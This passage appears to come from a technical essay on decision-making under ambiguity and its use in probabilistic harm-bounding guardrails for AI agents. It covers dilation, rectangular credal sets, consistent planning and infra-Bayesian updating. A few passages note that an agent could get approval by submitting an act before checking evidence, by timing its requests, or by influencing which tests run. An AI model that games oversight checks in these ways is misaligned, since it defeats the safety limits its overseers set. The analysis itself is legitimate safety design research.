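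The two values differ in a variation on the tree, where one button pays 10 on black or yellow and a second pays 10 on red only. Without information, the chooser presses the first button, for a worst case of 3.33. If they will hear whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, they plan to press the first button if it is yellow and the second if it isn't. This plan amounts to a bet on red or yellow and has a worst case of 6.67, so the information is worth 3.33. If they can't commit, they will press the first button whatever they hear, so the information is worth nothing.

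Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered a defence based on commitment. A player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because the urge to smoke is physical. But they see a credal set as only a tool for thinking about uncertainty, so someone who expects it to mislead them later should replace it instead of hiding evidence from themselves.

Siniscalchi answers that the theory concerns preferences, and that people can discard any model if they dislike the choices it prescribes. If they have thought carefully and still prefer red before the news and black after it, a critic is only expressing a different taste. He sees no principled way to distinguish this change of preference from a smoker's urge for a cigarette.

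The reply rebuts the charge that a maxmin chooser dislikes information as such, but it does not reduce the loss. The chooser with foresight still gives up either 3.33 or the evidence to protect the plan from a later self who has the same goals and better information. A smoker who throws away cigarettes has a better reason, because they are protecting their health from an urge they would rather not have.

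In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Klaus Nehring agrees with the critics that existing theories do not show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he thinks that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, and that these depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler exposed weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

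### When evidence keeps arriving

Foresight is more complicated when the chooser can keep gathering evidence. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a maxmin chooser who updates prior by prior and knows that their preferences may change. In one example, the head of a biotech company looks for proof that a new drug works. Searching costs money. She can find proof only if the drug works, so the longer she searches without finding any, the less likely the drug is to work.

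Suppose the probabilities in her credal set that the drug works initially range from 40% to 80%. She then searches long enough to have a 75% chance of finding proof if the drug works, but finds none. The range falls to between 14% and 50%. Early on, her main worry is the low end of the range, where a long search wastes money. When the time comes to give up, her main worry is the high end, because dropping the drug would be a mistake if it works and she has just been unlucky. She therefore keeps searching longer than she originally wanted.

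She can foresee this in advance. If there is enough ambiguity at the start, she may give up at a random moment before her worst case changes, typically well before a Bayesian would stop. A larger credal set makes both problems worse, so an outside observer might see the same person give up too soon on one project and search too long on another.

### When any observation widens the range

In the three-colour tree, the chooser abandons the plan only if the ball is not yellow. In other decision problems, choosers can be certain in advance that they will abandon their plan. This can happen with dilation, where the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the chooser observes. In a 1993 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out when dilation occurs.

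Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give an example with two coin tosses. Each toss has a probability of exactly one half of landing heads, but nobody knows whether the tosses are connected. The credal set therefore includes distributions in which the second toss always matches the first, always differs from it, or does anything in between. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one half under every distribution. Once the result of the first toss is known, that probability ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, whether the result was heads or tails.

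Suppose a ticket costs €4 and pays €10 if the second toss lands heads. A maxmin chooser values buying it at €1 before the first toss, but at −€4 after seeing that toss, whatever the result. They would therefore pay up to €1 extra to buy the ticket without seeing the first toss.

A guardrail can have the same problem with only two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses have equal weights and both assign probability one-half to a warning light being on, but they differ on what the light implies for a proposed act.

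| | Harm probability, light unseen | Light on | Light off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hypothesis | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Posterior average | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Harm bound | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of c = 0.05, the guardrail accepts the act if nobody looks at the light, but rejects it once anyone has looked, whether the light is on or off. An agent seeking approval therefore has a reason to submit the act before checking the light.

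In a comment published with the 1994 paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. This is true of the light, whose meaning differed between the two hypotheses from the start, and it helps explain why the bound rises. But the guardrail still allows the act before anyone looks at the light and blocks it afterward, and its designers know in advance that this will happen.

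Dilation also occurs outside specially built examples. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if a credal set leaves the probability of even one event open, adding independent coin tosses is enough to create an event that dilates. They also found that the shape of a set can matter more than its size. Among a broad class of sets surrounding the uniform distribution, only those that limit the ratio between the highest and lowest density are immune to dilation.

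They could not say how often dilation affects events that people care about, and they advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it. They mentioned real cases, including an expert system whose developers suggested not gathering the information that causes dilation. They also disagreed with each other about how serious the problem is, and Wasserman regarded one of the consistency failures that dilation causes as unacceptable.

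More data may not help in time. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, note that Bayesians often rely on results showing that differences between priors disappear in the long run, whereas dilation is a short-run problem. According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation can even persist in the long run under certain models. In the warning light example, observing the light alone, however many times, cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Only the results of the act could, and those results never occur if a guardrail blocks the act.

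### Jumps in the harm bound

In the dilation example, the guardrail used the same set of hypotheses throughout. But new evidence can also add hypotheses to the plausible set or remove them, which ordinary prior-by-prior updating never does.

In the running example with κ = 0.1, the plausible set contains h₁ and h₂, and the harm bound is 0.04. Suppose an observation is three times as likely under h₃ as under the other two. Multiplying the weight of h₃ by 3 and rescaling gives weights of 0.636, 0.227 and 0.136. Now h₃ passes the cutoff, so the bound jumps to 0.50, even though the observation has not changed the probability of harm under any hypothesis.

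| How many times as likely under h₃ | Weight of h₃ | Posterior average | Harm bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.084 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.184 | 0.50 |

The harm bound jumps when the observation is about 2.1 times as likely under h₃ as under the others. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average begins to refuse the act at a ratio of about 1.4, sooner than one that uses the bound. The next observation can easily reverse the jump. If it is a third as likely under h₃ as under the others, the weights return to their starting values and the bound falls back to 0.04.

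Jumps are most dangerous when a job has several stages. Suppose an AI system is moving a hospital's patient records to new software in two stages. If it completes both, the harm probabilities are those of the running example. If it stops after the first stage, the records are split between two systems, and the chance of harm is 0.40 under every hypothesis. Between the stages, an error message appears with probability 0.2 under h₁ and h₂, and 0.6 under h₃. Let the threshold c be 0.10.

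At the start, the harm bound of the completed job is 0.04, so the guardrail accepts the first stage. If the message appears, the bound for finishing jumps to 0.50 and the guardrail refuses the second stage, which leaves the hospital with a 0.40 chance of harm. A maxmin chooser would also stop, because 0.40 is lower than 0.50. Someone who minimised average harm would finish, because the average is only 0.084, and so would an agent under a guardrail that compared the average with c. (With c = 0.05, that guardrail would refuse too, so a cap on the average can also interrupt a plan.)

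A guardrail that anticipates the possible interruption would refuse the first stage, because under h₂ the chance of harm from starting is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.112, which exceeds the threshold. If someone turned off the error messages, nothing would interrupt the job and the bound would be 0.04, so the guardrail would accept it. Like the chooser who turns down free information, this guardrail allows the plan only if it will not receive the evidence.

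A lower cutoff does not remove the problem. At κ = 0.04, h₃ is already in the plausible set and the bound is 0.50. An observation only three quarters as likely under h₃ as under the others removes h₃ from the set, and the bound drops to 0.04. An agent that can influence which tests are run, or when it asks for approval, could wait for the bound to drop.

Designers who want only a limit on the true probability of harm can tolerate these jumps, because the guarantee proved by Bengio and colleagues holds before and after every jump if κ is low enough. In the hospital example, though, the harm results from the guardrail refusing an act, and the guarantee covers only acts that it accepts.

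## Can consistency over time be restored, and at what cost?

A person who makes Ellsberg's choices cannot both keep to every plan and choose only by what can still happen. Any repair must therefore give up some of those choices, some of the plans, or the principle that only what can still happen matters. Decision theorists and AI safety researchers have tried all three. For a guardrail that judges a sequence of acts, each repair leads to a different design and sometimes a different verdict.

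### Rectangular sets

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) keeps both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the credal set. It starts from a fixed event tree, which specifies what the chooser will learn and when. Any distribution on the tree splits into the probabilities of the next piece of news and the probabilities of everything that follows, conditional on that news.

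A credal set is rectangular if these parts are interchangeable. Suppose the chooser will first learn whether an event F has happened. Take any three distributions m, p and p′ from the set. Rectangularity requires that the set also contain

m(F) · p(· | F) + m(not F) · p′(· | not F),

which combines the chance of F according to m with p's account of what follows F and p′'s account of what follows otherwise. The same must hold at every later point in the tree.

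Epstein and Schneider consider a chooser who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point and cares only about what can still happen. They prove that, under mild further assumptions, this chooser is dynamically consistent exactly when the credal set is rectangular and the chooser updates it prior by prior. Similarly, an expected utility maximizer is dynamically consistent exactly when they update by Bayes' rule.

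With a rectangular set, the chooser can work backwards from the end of the tree. If all payoffs come at the end, the value of a plan at each point is

the lowest value, over all m in the set, of m(F) · (value after F) + m(not F) · (value after not F).

A plan that is better after every possible piece of news then cannot be worse beforehand, which is what dynamic consistency requires.

Any credal set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes this as adding experts to a group until their beliefs form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. In the committee that Bengio and colleagues imagine, a new member might combine one colleague's theory about today with another's about tomorrow.

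In the three-colour urn, the enlarged set lets the probability of black range from 1/9 to 1, although the chooser knows that a third of the balls are black. The chooser first learns whether the ball is yellow. If the urn has no red balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1/3, and a ball that is not yellow must be black. If the urn has no yellow balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1, and a ball that is not yellow has a 1/3 chance of being black. Two of the new members combine the chance of "not yellow" from one urn with the chance of black, given "not yellow", from the other. One gives black a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the other gives it a probability of 1 × 1 = 1.

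| Bet | Lowest expected payoff, original set | Lowest expected payoff, enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

The chooser now plans to bet on black whether or not yellow pays, and still wants to after the news. But they no longer prefer red or yellow to black or yellow, which is one of the choices the theory was meant to allow. A narrower set of priors may not preserve that preference. In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, the worst-case chance of winning the bet with known odds falls from 0.67 to 0.44, while that of the other bet stays at 0.50.

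Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case, but they think it is natural in many others, especially where people's beliefs concern one step at a time. One of their examples is a quantity that goes up or down by one in each period, where people know only that the chance of a rise lies within some interval.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and someone bets that two tosses will differ. If the chance is the same for both tosses, the bet wins with a probability of at least 0.48. The rectangular set also allows the chance of heads to be 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail, which lowers the minimum probability of winning to 0.40. This lower minimum is reasonable if the chance of heads might change between tosses, but too pessimistic if it stays the same.

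Epstein and Schneider reply that the enlarged set may include distributions that the chooser does not consider possible, because it represents the chooser's preferences, which also reflect reasoning backwards from the end. This reply answers the complaint that nobody believes the urn is entirely black. It also means that the lowest value over the set is no longer the worst case among the models the chooser takes seriously.

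Rectangularity also depends on what the chooser learns first. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find that, for this urn, the original set is already rectangular if the chooser first learns whether the ball is black, but not if the chooser first learns whether it is yellow or whether it is red. They object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information a person receives. Epstein and Schneider cover the yellow and red signals by enlarging the set, but then a person's willingness to bet on red or yellow depends on which signal will come first.

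Switching to the milder smooth rule does not avoid the problem. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that this rule can combine consistency with consequentialism only under a condition similar to rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that under a standard monotonicity assumption, people who value consumption over time by working backwards must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome does not change how cautious they are. The maxmin rule and the exponential version of the smooth rule have this property, but many other rules do not.

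### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers use the same condition to plan for systems whose behaviour they know only roughly. In a Markov decision process, the probability of moving to each state depends on the current state and the action taken. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published work on a robust version, in which the planner knows only a set of possible probabilities for each move. If an imagined opponent can choose afresh from that set at every move, the planner can work backwards as Epstein and Schneider's chooser does.

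Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that such a process is equivalent to a game between two players with opposite interests, where one picks the action and the other picks the probabilities. Assuming such an opponent is a sensible precaution for a robot among people, whose behaviour may change in response to what the robot did. But if the planner is dealing with a machine that has one fixed but unknown fault rate, it will be too cautious, because the opponent can change the rate over time and the machine can't.

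### Updating to fit the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a different way to restore consistency in 2007. Their chooser makes the best plan at the start and then updates in whatever way keeps that plan optimal. Before updating, the chooser discards any distributions in the credal set that would lead it to abandon the plan after the news.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein work this out for the urn with 120 balls. When yellow pays 10, the plan is to bet on red. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the chooser discards every distribution that corresponds to fewer than 20 red balls. Red and black then each have a chance between 1/3 and 2/3, so both bets have a minimum expected payoff of 3.33 and the chooser can keep to the plan. Discarding slightly more makes red strictly better. When yellow pays nothing, the plan is to bet on black, and the chooser can follow it without discarding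 any distributions.

This preserves Ellsberg's choices and the plans based on them, but it gives up consequentialism, because the chooser's beliefs after the news now depend on a prize that nobody can still win. An example adapted slightly from Siniscalchi shows a more extreme effect. An urn holds 30 black balls, at most 31 red ones and enough yellow ones to make 90. If yellow pays 10, the best plan is to bet on red, and to keep to it the chooser must discard every possibility except 30 or 31 red balls. The chance of red is then between 0.50 and 0.51. If yellow pays nothing, the same news leaves a range from 0 to 0.51. The chooser has identical information about the urn in both cases, but faces almost no ambiguity in the first and a great deal in the second.

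Siniscalchi does not think this is inconsistent, since the method is designed to make beliefs depend on the plan. He objects because ambiguity is supposed to reflect a person's information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add the practical complaint that the updating rule depends on the best plan, so the chooser must work out that plan for the whole tree before using the rule. By then, the rule only confirms what the plan already prescribed. A Bayesian can wait and calculate only for the news that arrives.

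In Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's approach to robust control, how the chooser updates also depends on the chosen plan. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the chooser starts with all distributions within a fixed distance of a reference model and finds the one that is worst for that plan. After news arrives, the chooser keeps only the distributions that are no further from the reference model than that worst one, measured over the remaining events.

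### Planning around later choices

In Siniscalchi's own theory, consistent planning, the chooser accepts that their preferences will change. The theory applies the economist Robert Strotz's idea, published in the 1950s, of choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The chooser starts with the last decisions in the tree, uses the updated credal set to predict each one, and deletes the options they will reject. They then move back one decision, judge each remaining option by the preferences they will have at that point, and repeat this until they reach the present.

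This approach gives up dynamic consistency but keeps consequentialism and doesn't restrict the credal set. The chooser never pays for an option and then fails to use it, as a naive chooser can. The drawback is that the chooser cannot carry out some plans, even though nobody else prevents it. This is why the chooser in the last section turned down free information. In a richer example of Siniscalchi's with four possible states, being unable to commit makes information less valuable, but it still has some value.

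Siniscalchi allows for commitment by defining preferences over decision trees instead of acts. A tree that offers only the bet on red after the news differs from one that offers both bets, and a chooser can reasonably prefer the smaller tree. The chooser can then prefer at the start to be bound to red and still prefer black later, because choosing a tree is different from choosing a bet within it.

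Predicting one's later choices becomes difficult when decisions are frequent. Auster and colleagues treat the head of the biotech company in the last section as a series of players, each of whom decides whether to continue the search given what the later ones will do. With enough ambiguity, she can perversely spend more time searching when the drug is in fact less likely to work. Under a rectangular set, her earlier and later choices would not conflict, because the same distribution would be the worst one throughout.

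### Carrying forward the branches not taken

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 as a theory of learning for AI agents. It also evaluates plans by their worst case, but it changes what an agent remembers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the update rule in a form simple enough to calculate.

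Each member of the agent's set is a pair: a weight for every possible history, and a single number called the offset. Its value for a plan is the weighted sum of the plan's payoffs plus the offset, and the agent uses the lowest value over all pairs. At the start, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the offsets are 0. When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it changes each pair as follows:

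- It sets the weights of all histories outside L to 0 and leaves the other weights as they are.
- It adds to the offset the expected payoff that the plan would have earned outside L.

A final rescaling, the same for every pair, gives a sure payoff of 0 the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 the value 1, without changing the ranking.

In the three-colour urn, let r be the probability of red and suppose yellow pays 10. After the news that the ball is not yellow, the weight of black is 1/3, the weight of red is r and the offset is 10 × (2/3 − r). Before rescaling, the two bets have these values:

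- Red: 10r + 10 × (2/3 − r) = 6.67, whatever r is.
- Black: 3.33 + 10 × (2/3 − r), which is lowest at r = 2/3, where it equals 3.33.

The agent therefore still prefers red, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, the offset is 0. Red then has a worst case of 0 and black is worth 3.33, so the agent keeps to black, as planned in that tree.

These are the same values the two plans had before the draw. The rule works because the offset restores what the update removed, so the agent always ranks its options as it did at the start. Savage's updating rule needed the sure-thing principle so that payoffs outside the event would not matter. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this principle because it uses the payoffs its plan would have produced outside the event.

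So infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism too. But its agent can keep to its plan without discarding any distribution, so no one has to explain why it stopped believing in some of them. The calculation is also easier, because an implementation needs to track only the corners of the set, and the update moves them without creating new ones. If the set has one member, the offset is the same for every option and drops out, which leaves Bayes' rule.

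### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Kosoy and Appel are concerned more with agents whose hypotheses are all incomplete than with Ellsberg's urns. Standard results about learning assume that the true account of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent. They instead allow a model that gives only a set of probability distributions for the result of each action. In one of their examples, a household robot has fairly exact probabilities for its own movements but only a set of possibilities for what people will do. Such a model is true if the world always stays within the set, however it behaves there.

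Their measure of success is regret, which for a true model is

(number of rounds) × (highest reward per round that the model guarantees) − (expected total reward).

If a true model guarantees a reward of at best 0.4 per round, an agent with low regret earns close to 0.4 or more on average, even when the world responds to its past behaviour. If a more informative true model guarantees 0.6, the agent must earn close to 0.6 or more. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret that are far apart but still determine which collections of models allow regret to grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. For robust Markov decision processes played in repeated episodes, their upper bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound is 10 times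 as high and the old one about 22 times as high.

They do not have an efficient algorithm that achieves this for Markov decision processes. Their models are also ordinary credal sets, one for each action, so the results are evidence that agents can learn from incomplete models, but not evidence about the offset.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on simple choices between two options. In one test, the first option pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round. The agent always picks the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst result beat those of the Bayesian agents, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread probability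 evenly over the range would also pick the second option.

Another test is more informative. One option pays off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better option is also a trap that occasionally subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that pick the option with the higher expected reward. Regret is the difference between the reward from the best policy for the true world and the reward the agent gets.

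| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times as high as the Bayesian's, but it avoids a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs. Any worst-case rule involves this kind of trade-off. The tests do not show whether the offset helps, because every round offers the same simple choice and the agent never has a plan it could abandon halfway. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems for future work.

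### Guardrails that check one step at a time

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested checks one action at a time. To see what this leaves out, take a plan with two steps. Hypothesis A gives a 0.1 chance of harm at step one and none at step two, and hypothesis B gives the reverse. Each hypothesis gives the whole plan a 0.10 chance of harm, so the plan's harm bound is 0.10. A guardrail that picks the worst hypothesis afresh at each step and adds up the risk gets

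0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

With a threshold of 0.15 for the whole plan, it would refuse a plan that passes under both hypotheses.

The rectangular version of the set gives 0.19, the harm probability under a combined hypothesis that follows A at step one and B at step two. This is too high if either A or B is true, but 0.10 is too low if an opponent or a changing environment could make both steps dangerous.

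Checking each step separately against c does not limit the risk of the whole plan. Suppose there are 25 steps and 25 hypotheses, each of which puts a 0.1 chance of harm on a different step and none on the others. The harm bound is 0.1 for each step and also 0.1 for the whole plan. If a single hypothesis instead gives a 0.1 chance of harm at every step, the bound for each step is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one harm is about 0.93. With c = 0.1, the guardrail accepts every step in both cases. Proposition 4.5 does not prevent this, because it only guarantees that each step's true risk is within its bound.

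Designers can limit the total in two ways. They can give the agent a harm budget for the whole job and subtract each step's harm bound from it. This is nearly the same as using a rectangular set, but slightly stricter, since the two-step plan would use up 0.20. A budget of 0.10 spread evenly over 25 steps allows only 0.004 for each. Alternatively, they can calculate a single bound on harm occurring at any point in the plan. The guarantee in Proposition 4.5 then covers the whole plan if κ is low enough, but the agent has to submit the plan in advance, including how it will respond to each piece of news.

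The designs also differ in how they handle new information. In the last section's warning-light example, an act had a 0.04 chance of harm under both hypotheses, but the light meant opposite things under each, so looking at it raised the harm bound to 0.08 whatever it showed. The next table applies each repair to this act, with c = 0.05.

| Guardrail | Bound before anyone looks | Bound after looking | Verdict |
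| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks each act by the current bound (no repair) | 0.04 | 0.08 | Allows the act only before anyone looks |
| Uses the rectangular set for a tree in which the light comes first | 0.08 | 0.08 | Refuses in both cases |
| Predicts its own later refusals (consistent planning) | 0.04 for acting at once | 0.08 | Allows acting at once and treats "look, then act" as "look, then do nothing" |
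| Approves the plan, then drops hypotheses that conflict with it (Hanany and Klibanoff) | 0.04 | 0 | Allows the act in both cases |
| Approves the plan, then carries forward the other branch (infra-Bayesian) | 0.04 | 0.04 | Allows the act in both cases |

The infra-Bayesian figure omits the final rescaling so it can be compared with c. If the light is on, each hypothesis contributes 0.04 in total, which comes entirely from the branch that happened for the first hypothesis (0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04) and entirely from the other branch for the second.

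Dropping hypotheses to protect the plan is a bad idea for a guardrail because it removes the hypothesis that now predicts harm, and the bound of 0 is wrong if that hypothesis is true. The infra-Bayesian guardrail keeps both hypotheses. Its 0.04 is a correct limit on how often the policy of acting regardless of the light will do harm, but the risk of this particular act may be 0.08. Designers could accept that if they want to limit harm over many similar cases, but not if they have promised that no single act's risk will exceed 0.05. The rectangular guardrail keeps that promise by refusing an act whose risk was 0.04 under each hypothesis beforehand.

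The rectangular repair is harder to apply to Bengio and colleagues' plausible set than to a fixed list, because the guardrail reselects its hypotheses after each observation. A combination of A and B also has no posterior weight of its own, so the cutoff κ cannot determine whether it belongs in the set.

Even with a fixed rectangular set, a cap on the probability of harm can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose there is only one hypothesis, so there is no ambiguity. A test during the job gives a bad result with probability 0.2, after which finishing has a 0.2 chance of harm. After a good result, finishing is harmless. The whole job has a 0.04 chance of harm, so a guardrail with c = 0.05 allows the agent to start, but it blocks the agent from finishing after a bad result. The threshold causes this reversal, not the credal set. The reversal prevents harm if the agent can stop safely, but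 not in a case like the hospital's records, where stopping halfway is itself dangerous.
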